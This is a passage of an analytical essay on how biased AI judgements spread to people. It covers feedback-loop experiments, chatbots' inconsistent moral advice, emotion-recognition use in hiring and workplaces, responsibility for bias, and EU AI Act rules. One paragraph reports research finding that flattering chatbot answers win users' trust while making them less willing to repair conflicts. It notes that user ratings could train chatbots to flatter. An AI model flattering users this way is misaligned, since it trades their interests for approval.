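*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias from people to a neural network and on to other people. First, 50 participants each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, with each set shown for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy expression, ranked from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy), so every set had a correct answer about the pictures, though not about anyone's feelings. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.08 per cent of the time. More than half of that excess came from the first quarter of the session.

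Glickman and Sharot trained a network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them more sad. It classified 65.33 per cent as more sad, so a bias of 3 points had grown to 15. To find out why, they retrained it on other labels:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
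| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight excess of "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, "more sad" has a small lead for every set, and the network exaggerates that lead as a majority vote would. A small bias therefore does much more damage when the annotators are also inconsistent.

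Fifty new participants then worked with the biased network. On their own, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. In each of the next 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.72 per cent of disagreements. They also learned to see more sadness, or at least to report it, before they saw the network's answer in each trial. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.72 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.44 per cent in the last.

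When people replaced the network, the bias did not grow. Fifty participants studied 100 answers from the original group, then judged new sets and called 54.8 per cent of them more sad. Another 50 participants worked with the first 50's answers, and the share of sets they called more sad hardly changed, from 50.6 to 51.45 per cent.

In this comparison, the network was more biased than the human partners, and participants also knew that it was a machine. To separate the effects of these two differences, Glickman and Sharot misled two further groups about whether their partner was a human or a machine.

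| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 32.72% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.84% | 3.85 points |
| People | Network | 31.84% | 2.49 points |
| People | Person | 11.27% | 0.85 points |

Participants changed their answers two to three times as often when they believed a machine had disagreed with them. The bias they picked up over time depended both on whether they believed the answers came from a machine and on the answers themselves. A call-centre supervisor knows the scores come from software and may see hundreds of them, as in the first row, but also knows the workers and sees them for longer than half a second.

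Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but they did not complete it by training a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced. They also did not measure how long the effect lasts. The bias was towards sadness in general, not against any group.

Another of their experiments, with 100 people, dealt more directly with prejudice. Participants picked which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had drawn White men 85 per cent of the time. These participants chose White men 32.36 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.20 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.42 to 27.28 per cent. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022), people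 who saw biased emotion estimates formed more positive or more negative impressions of others, in line with the estimates.

Accurate algorithms can also improve people's judgement. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.03 to 13.48 points. A biased algorithm, which overstated the percentage by about 25 points, raised their estimates by about 2 points. Relative to where participants started, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. A biased score may therefore influence a supervisor who feels unaffected by it.

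### Following and judging moral advice

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment run three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers had asked ChatGPT, in various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and had received answers both for and against. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 US residents. Each participant then judged either the usual trolley problem, with a switch, or a version in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge. The researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT for some participants and to an unnamed moral advisor for others.

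In both versions, participants who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference, although in the bridge version the advisor had more influence than ChatGPT, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

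Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure alone does not prove that they were mistaken. Suppose 50 per cent of people would approve of the sacrifice unaided, 60 per cent approve after advice in favour and 40 per cent after advice against. The advice then needs to have changed only one answer in ten, and 90 per cent of participants could truthfully say it had not affected their answer. Krügel and colleagues found better evidence of a mistake when they asked participants what they would have judged without advice. If people could discount the advice correctly, their answers would be the same whether it was for or against the sacrifice, but the answers still differed between the two groups. Only 67 per cent thought that other people would have made the same judgement without the advice.

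The analysis covers only the 767 participants, 41 per cent of the total, who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. Krügel and colleagues registered this rule in advance, but people who remember advice probably read it more carefully, so the effect on an inattentive user may be smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the arguments for or against the sacrifice had more influence.

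A follow-up by Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, had 1,925 participants across two studies. ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's on moral questions and some others. It influenced decisions based on negative emotions less, and had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more easily influenced by both expert and AI advice, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

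*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) studied whether people agree with an AI's moral judgements, rather than whether those judgements influence them. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, which are now several generations old. Another 153 people read these answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reasons. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71 per cent when they came from davinci-003.

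In scenarios with no moral stakes, readers agreed more with answers that people had written. In "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing the stranger off the bridge, they agreed more with the models' answers, though this preference was statistically significant only for davinci-003. There was no clear difference in less direct dilemmas, such as flipping the switch. In all three kinds of scenario, readers agreed more overall with answers they believed people had written, and they often preferred a model's moral reasoning while believing it was a person's.

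Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But the readers chose the labels themselves, so they may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine had written it. Krügel and colleagues assigned the source at random and found that it hardly mattered, which somewhat supports this alternative. However, their participants were receiving advice, while Garcia's were grading it. Researchers could settle the question by repeating the 2026 experiment with randomly assigned labels.

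Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to be shorter and to include typing errors. Another 77 readers found the source of these versions harder to guess and showed no preference for the AI answers in personal dilemmas. Some of the earlier preference may therefore have been for polished writing. But length and typing errors did not predict agreement when the researchers analysed them separately, so polish is at best part of the explanation.

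Agreeing with users can have moral consequences. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The answers also increased users' trust in the AI and their preference for it. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers share that preference, their ratings will train it to flatter. A chatbot that tells the employee she is entirely in the right may please her and make her less likely to talk to her colleague first.

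### Emotion recognition in use

The best-documented harm in hiring and employment involves three make-up artists at MAC, which is owned by Estée Lauder. The company told them to reapply for their jobs and record video interviews, and HireVue's recruitment software assessed the content of their answers and their expressions. The company made all three redundant, partly because of this assessment. None had been warned about her performance before, and they later won an out-of-court settlement, according to Personnel Today's *Estée Lauder staff win payout after being 'sacked by algorithm'* (2022). The women said nobody could tell them why they had failed. One who asked for an explanation got a stock sentence about algorithms and "15,000 data points", according to The Times' *Payout for Estée Lauder women 'sacked by algorithm'* (2022).

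It is unclear how much the women's expressions counted. Estée Lauder said that facial analysis made up 0.25 per cent of the whole assessment. HireVue had said that facial expressions made up 10 to 30 per cent of a candidate's score, according to *Consumer Cases*, a page from the US privacy group EPIC. Both figures could be right, because Estée Lauder also used data on job performance. If expressions made up 10 per cent of the interview score and 0.25 per cent of the whole assessment, the interview would have counted for only 2.5 per cent. In that case, expressions could have changed the result only for someone very close to the cut-off. The women lost their jobs after an assessment that included facial analysis, but there is no public evidence that a misread expression was the reason, or that the software treated one group worse than another.

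A Massachusetts man named Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS after it rejected him for a job, alleging that his HireVue interview, around January 2021, amounted to an illegal lie detector test. The Boston Globe (2023) reports that, according to the complaint, HireVue was analysing expressions, eye contact and tone of voice with technology from the company Affectiva. HMP Global Learning Network's *CVS settles prospective employee lie detector lawsuit* reports that the suit ended in a settlement. Nobody has shown that Baker's score caused his rejection. HireVue says it stopped using visual analysis in 2020, before the interview date in the complaint, and outsiders cannot resolve the contradiction without its records.

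In 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint over the software company Intuit's refusal to promote a deaf employee after a HireVue interview. The feedback allegedly advised her to "practice active listening", according to Law and the Workplace's *Another legal challenge to an AI interviewing tool* (2025). If the allegations are true, the software penalised her for a disability, but they do not establish that it assessed her emotions.

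The most detailed workplace record comes from Hungary, where the data protection authority fined a bank about €670,000 for analysing the emotions of people on customer service calls. The bank used the results to decide which customers to call back, according to DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022), and to rate its staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine over data processing* (2022) explains that the bank had not clearly informed callers and that the authority discovered the practice while investigating something else. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision. The case documents a violation of callers' data rights, but it doesn't identify a customer or worker whom the software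 misjudged.

Other reports provide less evidence of how these systems affect people. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that employers can now track the tone and pitch of staff conversations with customers. It also describes Patty, a headset chatbot at Burger King that detects when cashiers fail to say "please" and "thank you", a task that doesn't require judging anyone's feelings. The psychologist Cornelius König, who reviewed studies of electronic monitoring, found little evidence that it improves performance and told the magazine that it matters less than employers assume. Patents show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on workers' emotions, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), but companies patent many things they never use.

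Scientific American reports that companies were using or testing systems to monitor classrooms for boredom and disruption, but does not describe how any particular pupil was treated. It also gives the more hopeful example of the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who uses modified Microsoft software in robots that teach social behaviour to children with autism. If a child looks angry, the robot changes its movements to calm the situation.

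Cases from public places mostly document use or planned use. At a conference in Liverpool in 2020, Zenus used 24 discreet cameras to analyse visitors' expressions for "happiness" and "engagement". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told Scientific American that such analysis is more reliable for crowds than for individuals, because a method that beats chance becomes informative when applied to many people. Analysing a crowd would not remove a bias that affects every face of a certain kind.

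It can be disputed whether emotion recognition was used at all. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) reports on documents the campaign group obtained about AI cameras at eight British stations. The documents show that the rail company Network Rail proposed using passengers' emotions to measure satisfaction and increase advertising revenue. Lancefield's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who said that no emotion analysis took place. The company did send images to Amazon's Rekognition to estimate passengers' age and sex, but has since stopped. The documents are good evidence that Network Rail considered reading emotions, but not that it did so.

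### Microsoft withdraws its emotion scores

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would no longer infer emotions from faces. It also retired estimates of gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers could not use these features from 21 June 2022, and existing customers kept access until 30 June 2023.

Microsoft (2022) cited experts inside and outside the company who raised privacy concerns and noted the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. They also doubted that a link between an expression and a feeling would hold across uses, regions and groups of people. In a separate announcement, Microsoft said customers could misuse predictions of emotion and subject people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Neither announcement identifies anyone harmed by the predictions. Microsoft was responding to doubts about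 validity and to a risk of harm, so its decision does not show how often harm occurred.

The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft kept the capabilities for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, an app for people with disabilities. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the retirement applied only to Azure Face. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft promised only careful analysis.

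### Why the field evidence is thin

Vendors control the software and the data behind it, so outsiders usually have to rely on the vendors' claims about how it performs. HireVue hired an outside auditor to check for bias, but Scientific American describes this as rare. The people affected seldom see their scores. The make-up artists knew they had lost their jobs, but a customer whom the Hungarian bank never called back had no reason to suspect that software had ranked the call.

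Counting reported incidents does not solve this problem. *Incident 454* in the AI Incident Database is Rhue's audit of basketball players' portraits, and the entry lists "Black people" as the allegedly harmed party. The audit is evidence about two products, but nobody had used the scores to make a decision about the players. The database will also miss any worker whose supervisor acts on a false anger score without telling anyone.

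Even complete records of who was punished would not isolate the software's effect, because a biased supervisor might have done the same without it. Suppose that supervisors who receive no emotion scores reprimand 4 per cent of workers in one group and 6 per cent in another. In otherwise similar offices with scores, they reprimand 5 and 9 per cent. An investigator who sees only the second set of offices finds a gap of 4 points and may blame the software for all of it. But 2 of those points were there without it, so the software's own contribution to the gap is

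(9 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 2 points.

Researchers would need about 17,600 workers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is about 4,400 from each group in offices with the software and 4,400 from each group in offices without it. Few employers have 17,600 call-centre staff, so several would have to share their records.

Those records would need to include the original recording, the score, the software version and the alert threshold. They would also have to show whether the supervisor saw the score, what the supervisor thought beforehand and what happened to the worker. Checking for bias requires knowing which group the worker belongs to, and checking for accuracy requires at least the worker's own account of how he or she felt. In hiring, the records must include rejected applicants. A manager at Airtame, a technology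 company that used Retorio's software, showed Scientific American a chart in which several recent sales hires with better personality scores had performed better, but the chart could not show how well rejected applicants would have done.

Researchers would do better to compare offices randomly assigned to work with or without the software than to hide the scores for a random half of each supervisor's calls. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the network changed the judgments of faces that people made before seeing its answer. A supervisor who had learned the software's bias would likewise apply it to the calls without scores, so comparing the two halves would understate the software's influence. It would also be better to record how supervisors in both groups of offices judged their workers before the software arrived.

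## What designers and deployers are responsible for

A common defence of a prejudiced model is that it merely reflects society. On this view, the model is not to blame because it learned from people's judgements, which were prejudiced before any engineer collected them. Society should change first, and models will then become less prejudiced too.

This is partly right, since engineers did not teach annotators to see women's smiles as happier than men's. Some users also want the bias left in, such as a historian who uses word embeddings to study old prejudices.

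Models often distort the human judgments they learn from. Glickman and Sharot's network turned a 3-point bias in its labels into a 15-point one, and most of the chatbots that Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested leaned towards "no" far more than people did. The people who supply those judgments are also rarely a fair sample of society. Delphi learned from American crowd workers, and the Moral Machine's voters were mostly young, educated men. Even when a model does mirror society, that defence only justifies describing a bias, not acting on it. A pollster does nothing wrong by publishing the finding that most landlords distrust a minority, but a landlord who uses it to choose tenants does. Like that landlord, an employer who disciplines workers over their anger scores is acting on a bias.

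### Seven choices and how to check them

At each stage from planning to use, someone makes a choice and could have run a check on it.

| Choice | Who makes it | What they could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | The product team | How often annotators pick "none of these" when they can | Feelings that do not show |
| Cases | Whoever collects the data | How many cases of each kind come from each group | Groups that nobody thought to count |
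| Annotators | The collector or a labelling contractor | Whether the same expression gets the same label on different people | Errors that affect everyone alike, such as calling every scowl angry |
| Training objective | The model's developer | Whether the model's gaps between groups are wider than those in its labels | Prejudice that the model copies exactly |
| Fine-tuning | The chatbot's developer | Whether advice reverses when the question does | Consistent values that users do not share |
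| Threshold | Often the customer | The false positive rate for each group at that setting | What supervisors do with the alerts |
| Use | The customer | Outcomes in offices with and without the software | Harm too rare to show up in one company's records |

The choice of categories depends on a theory of emotion. Stark and Hoey describe three traditions, which treat emotions as drives that motivate action, as evaluations of a situation, or as felt experiences. Most commercial systems follow Ekman's version of the first, in which a facial expression is good evidence of an emotion. The ethologist Alan Fridlund also links expressions to motives, but regards them as social displays that provide no evidence about a person's inner state. If Fridlund is right, more accurate labels won't help, because the product isn't measuring emotion.

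The choice of annotators is easier to test. *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviews 43 works on the subject. One of them reports that white Westerners often label the data for algorithms that companies then use around the world. Before selling in a new country, a vendor could pay local annotators to relabel a few hundred faces. This would show where they disagree with the original annotators, but not how the people in the pictures felt.

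No single party can run all seven checks, because a vendor does not see what a supervisor does with an alert and an employer seldom knows who labelled the faces. But each can ask the other, and the employer can refuse to sign a contract that leaves its questions unanswered.

### Blame when many people contribute

Suppose the call-centre software labels a worker as angry when she is only concentrating, and she loses her bonus. The annotators spent a few seconds on each face and had never heard of the call centre. The researchers who published the pictures meant them for other researchers. The vendor used a standard dataset, the employer trusted the vendor, and the supervisor followed company policy. Each of them has an excuse, and none intended or foresaw the harm.

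Dividing blame in proportion to each contribution does not work, because the contributions interact. In the earlier example of an ambiguous smile, a majority vote widened the annotators' 10-point gap between women and men to 48 points. Neither the annotators' bias nor the vote would have produced the extra 38 points alone, so there is no obvious way to divide responsibility for them between the annotators and the person who chose majority voting.

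In *AI Emotion Recognition and Affective Injustice*, Dale and Gubka raise the same problem about an interviewer who rejects an applicant on the software's recommendation. The interviewer, the company, the designers or some combination of them might be responsible, and Dale and Gubka expect disagreement about this to slow down regulation.

Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its best-known formulation in 2004. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, and that nobody can fully predict a machine that learns. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later argued that there are several gaps: nobody may deserve blame, nobody may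 be able to explain the decision to the person it harmed, no official may answer for it to the public, and nobody may feel obliged to prevent the next case. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, because he thinks people's ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to handle these cases. John Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome, since handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it.

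Vendors can foresee most biases in emotion recognition, in that they can know a kind of mistake is likely without predicting any particular mistake. Rhue published the audit of basketball players' portraits in 2018, so anyone who has sold anger scores for faces since then could have known to test them on Black and white faces. It seems fair to hold a party responsible for a bias, even one it chose not to look for, if it could have known that such a bias was likely, tested for it at a reasonable cost, and changed or refused the product.

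By this standard, the annotators bear little responsibility, since they could not test anything. The vendor is responsible for the model's error rates. The employer is responsible for the threshold and for the policy on alerts, even if the vendor's labels were bad. A supervisor who was free to ask the worker what was going on, and didn't, also bears some responsibility.

A smaller gap in responsibility remains. Developers had less reason to look for a chatbot's tendency to answer "no" to moral questions before Cheung, Maier and Lieder measured it. It would be harsh to blame them for the first bad advice that resulted, but they became responsible for testing for it once the finding was public. Compensation also doesn't have to depend on blame. Many legal systems make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that anyone was careless, and lawmakers could extend that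 approach to other kinds of harm.

### Should emotion recognition be improved or abandoned?

Dale and Gubka think developers can solve much of the accuracy problem. They cite a 2021 test of four commercial services. None averaged above 68 per cent accuracy on older adults' faces, while accuracy for younger and middle-aged adults was often above 85 per cent. Developers can aim to close that gap. Dale and Gubka expect more varied training data to help, along with software that also considers gestures, the conversation and the setting.

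The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in The New York Times in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. An auditor can test face-reading software on ten thousand portraits in an afternoon, whereas a supervisor would tire and soon guess the purpose of the test. Once developers have measured a bias, they can often reduce it, as Chen and Joo did by changing the training penalty, but nobody can adjust a supervisor in this way.

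The argument that software is easier to correct than people is sound, but only if somebody has access to the software, a standard to test it against and a reason to act on the result. Without these, one product can spread the same bias to thousands of offices, whereas a prejudiced supervisor affects one. Glickman and Sharot's participants also changed their answers more often when they thought a machine disagreed with them than when they thought a person did. Unless someone is required to test it, biased software may therefore be worse than a biased person.

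Dale and Gubka's main argument would apply even to software that was always right about what people feel. They call an emotion apt if it fits the thing it is about and the person has good evidence for it. Anger at a remark is apt if the remark was offensive and the listener had good reason to think so. In their example, an interviewer makes a disparaging comment about a job applicant's race, sex or sexual orientation. Software correctly reports that the applicant was angry, and the interviewer rejects the applicant as a poor team player. The anger was apt, but the software's report would not show this.

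An employer could make serious mistakes even with software that detects anger perfectly. Suppose interviewers insult the applicant in 50 of 1,000 interviews, and 30 of those 50 applicants get angry. Of the other 950 applicants, 19 get angry for no good reason. The software correctly identifies all 49 angry applicants. If the employer rejects them all, 30 of the 49 (61 per cent) will be people who had good reason to be angry because its interviewers insulted them.

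Dale and Gubka use the term "affective indiscrimination" for mistaking someone's apt emotion for an inapt one. They consider it a form of affective injustice, which means treating people unjustly through their emotions or treating the emotions themselves unjustly. In their view, the mistake wrongs the applicant even if she gets the job, because she responded correctly to an insult and did not get the respect she was due. They accept that someone misled by good evidence may be blameless, but think the mistake still wrongs the applicant. Many readers will find that too strong, but the case against using such scores in hiring does not depend on it, because losing a job over justified anger is bad enough.

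One objection is that interviewers misjudge applicants' anger without any software, so the fault lies in social norms rather than in the technology. Dale and Gubka agree that the injustice is old, but reply that software can entrench it, because a number seems objective and people tend to feel that they understand something once they have a score for it. They also consider the objection that some jobs require people to hide their anger, and answer that nobody can control every facial movement and that a flight attendant who never showed anger would struggle to control a passenger who was endangering others.

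They doubt that software will ever judge aptness reliably, because it would have to know what the anger was about. An applicant might be remembering mistreatment in a previous job, which no recording of the interview would reveal. This limit is less firm than they suggest when the anger is about something in the interview itself. A current model that takes in both video and speech could connect an interviewer's remark to the applicant's scowl. It would then have to judge whether the remark was offensive, and any errors in that moral judgement would add to its errors in reading faces.

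People who would abandon the technology also raise objections that better accuracy would not resolve. Katirai's review concludes that the ethical problems are significant and "potentially insurmountable". Some of the works it covers warn that software that uses more context will need more sensors and more intrusive surveillance. This is a problem for Dale and Gubka's remedy, because the software would have to record people's gestures and surroundings to read their emotions more accurately. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, rejects the assumption that social life would benefit if everyone's feelings were easier to see. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) also warns that people may become alienated from their own emotions, and that a dominant group may impose its emotional norms on a marginalised one and treat that group's norms as deviant.

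The case for abandoning emotion recognition software is strongest where someone with power over a person acts on the score, as in hiring and discipline, and much weaker where the score only prompts a conversation. Dale and Gubka give the examples of a therapist who uses the software to help a patient notice a feeling, and a teacher who sees that a pupil is frustrated and asks why. In both cases, the patient or pupil can say that the software is wrong or explain what the feeling is about.

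### Whose morality should a model follow?

Delphi's developers followed majority opinion. The argument for this is that it prevents a few designers from imposing their own values, and anyone can check the result with a survey. The critics' objection to averaging opinions is hardest to answer when the majority is prejudiced. A developer also has to decide whose majority counts. Most people in one country might report the colleague who claimed false expenses, while most people in another might speak to her first.

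Moral theorists can give reasons for their views and can overrule a popular prejudice, as the German commission on automated driving did when it refused to let cars choose victims by age. But theorists disagree about many of the cases in which people want help, so a developer who chooses one theory often chooses the answer too. A utilitarian would ask how reporting the colleague would affect everybody, including her two children. A follower of Kant might ask whether the employee could want everyone in the same position to keep quiet about fraud.

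The people affected by a decision often know things that outsiders miss. Dorn and colleagues relied on such knowledge when they chose annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Deaf applicants could tell a vendor of interview software that its "listening" score actually measures hearing. But affected people can disagree, and some have a stake in the answer. The expenses decision, for example, affects the colleague, her children, her employer and her honest workmates. A developer should ask such groups what harms a model might cause them, but their answers will not always settle what the model should advise.

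Designers could also follow no single standard. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, rather than for the one true moral theory. Gabriel considered basing such principles on human rights, voting procedures, or the rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A chatbot can apply this idea by setting out the main considerations and asking for missing facts. This is still not neutral, because someone decides which views to include, and few people would want a balanced discussion of slavery. An answer without a verdict may also lead a hesitant user to do nothing.

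The best choice depends on whether the machine has to act. A car with failed brakes can only do one thing, and a public authority that voters can remove should set its rule. A chatbot advising the employee does not have to settle the question for her, but its advice should not change with the colleague's name or the way the employee words her question. Special instructions are an unreliable way to ensure this because they make some models more consistent and others less so. The developer should also publish who rated the answers, so that users can judge whose values the advice reflects.

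### The law in December 2026

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also applies to companies that sell such systems for this purpose. The Act cites doubts about the science, the risk of discrimination, and the power that employers and schools have over workers and students.

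The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly and the exceptions narrowly. The ban on workplace use extends to job interviews and probation. The medical exception requires certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft or fraud. The table applies the guidelines to specific uses.

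| Use | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Scoring job applicants' emotions from video | Banned |
| Detecting burnout or depression among staff | Banned |
| Inferring a worker's anger from typing rhythm | Banned |
| Inferring anger from the words of a text | Outside the ban |
| Helping an autistic employee through emotion recognition | Allowed as a medical use |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is not an emotion |
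| Training staff, if the results never affect their assessment or promotion | Allowed |
| Detecting customers' anger from their voices | Outside the ban, but high-risk |

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Member states may adopt rules that give workers more protection.

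The Act excludes text because it defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, not because of the evidence. The concerns about reliability and discrimination cited in the Act apply equally to programs that mistake AAVE for anger, yet an employer may still run those programs on its staff's messages if it complies with other laws.

Emotion recognition systems outside the ban count as high-risk, so their developers will have to look for, prevent and correct harmful biases from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to that date, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must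 comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells a biased customer-monitoring product before the 2027 deadline could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely if it does not significantly change the design.

The same regulation allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An employer who buys a system may do so, but the regulation expressly does not require it.

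Anyone using a permitted emotion recognition system must now generally tell the people exposed to it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the transparency rules kept their start date of 2 August 2026. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The draft includes smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate, as heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports.

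The Act has no comparable duty for moral advice from chatbots. Its list of stand-alone high-risk uses covers eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment, but not everyday moral advice. Chatbot providers must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, and they are subject to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation. No provision specifically requires developers to test whether moral advice reverses when the user rewords the question, or to reveal whose values shaped the advice. A chatbot can still become high-risk through its use, for instance if an employer has it recommend whom to dismiss.

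### An employer considers software that flags angry messages

A hypothetical company with offices in Dublin and Atlanta is considering a program that reads its staff's internal messages and alerts managers to angry ones. The head of human resources proposed it to stop bullying, so she is responsible for stating that purpose. Anger is a poor sign of bullying, because a bully can write calmly and the angry message may come from the victim. She could instead propose a better way to report bullying. Suppose she narrows the program's purpose to spotting heated arguments early, so that a manager can step in.

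The company's lawyer has to find out what the program analyses. If it uses only the words, it falls outside the ban on emotion recognition at work, but if it also uses typing rhythm, or voices from recorded calls, it would be illegal in Dublin. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a separate high-risk category covers tools that monitor workers' behaviour or assess their performance, so even a text-only program could be subject to the duties that start in December 2027. Data protection law already applies, and the lawyer must make sure the company consults the Dublin staff or their representatives as Irish law requires.

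The purchasing manager should ask the vendor how error rates differ between dialects and between native and non-native speakers, how often the model changes, and who labelled the training data. The vendor is responsible for answering truthfully. If it refuses to answer, the purchasing manager should end the purchasing process.

If the answers are satisfactory, a data analyst tests the program on the company's own messages, with the writers' permission. The writers say anonymously whether they were angry, and colleagues who know the dialect give a second opinion. Suppose staff send 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are angry, 1,000 are calm messages in AAVE and 8,900 are other calm messages. The program catches 80 of the angry messages, but it also wrongly flags 11 per cent of the calm messages in AAVE and 4 per cent of the other calm messages. The ratio between those two error rates is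 close to the one Dorn and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini.

Managers would then get 546 alerts a day, and 466 of them, or 85 per cent, would be false. Calm messages in AAVE would account for 24 per cent of the false alerts, although they are only about 10 per cent of all calm messages. The analyst would need only about 220 calm messages of each kind, all from different writers, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size. A smaller company could pool its messages with another customer's or ask the vendor to pay for a test.

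The head of human resources chooses the threshold. If a higher setting reduced the false alerts to 100 a day but caught only 40 of the angry messages, 71 per cent of the alerts would still be false. The analyst would also have to repeat the comparison between dialects, because a new threshold can change the gap.

The operations director writes the rules for using the alerts, and each manager is responsible for following them. A sensible rule would require a manager to read the whole conversation and speak to the writer before forming a view. If an engineer is angry because a colleague ignored the rota and left her on call for a third night, the manager should speak to the colleague. Alerts should stay out of performance records. Even with these rules, managers who see hundreds of alerts might come to think of some staff as hostile.

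The managing director makes the final decision, and given these figures she should refuse. She could reconsider if the vendor offered a version that warns only the writer before the message is sent and keeps no record. The writer knows whether she is angry and why, and can ignore the warning. The analyst would still need to test that version, because AAVE speakers might get needless warnings nearly three times as often as their colleagues. If the managing director buys the original version anyway, she is responsible for the false alerts that the test predicted, and the vendor shares that responsibility if it knew about the gap and did not disclose it.
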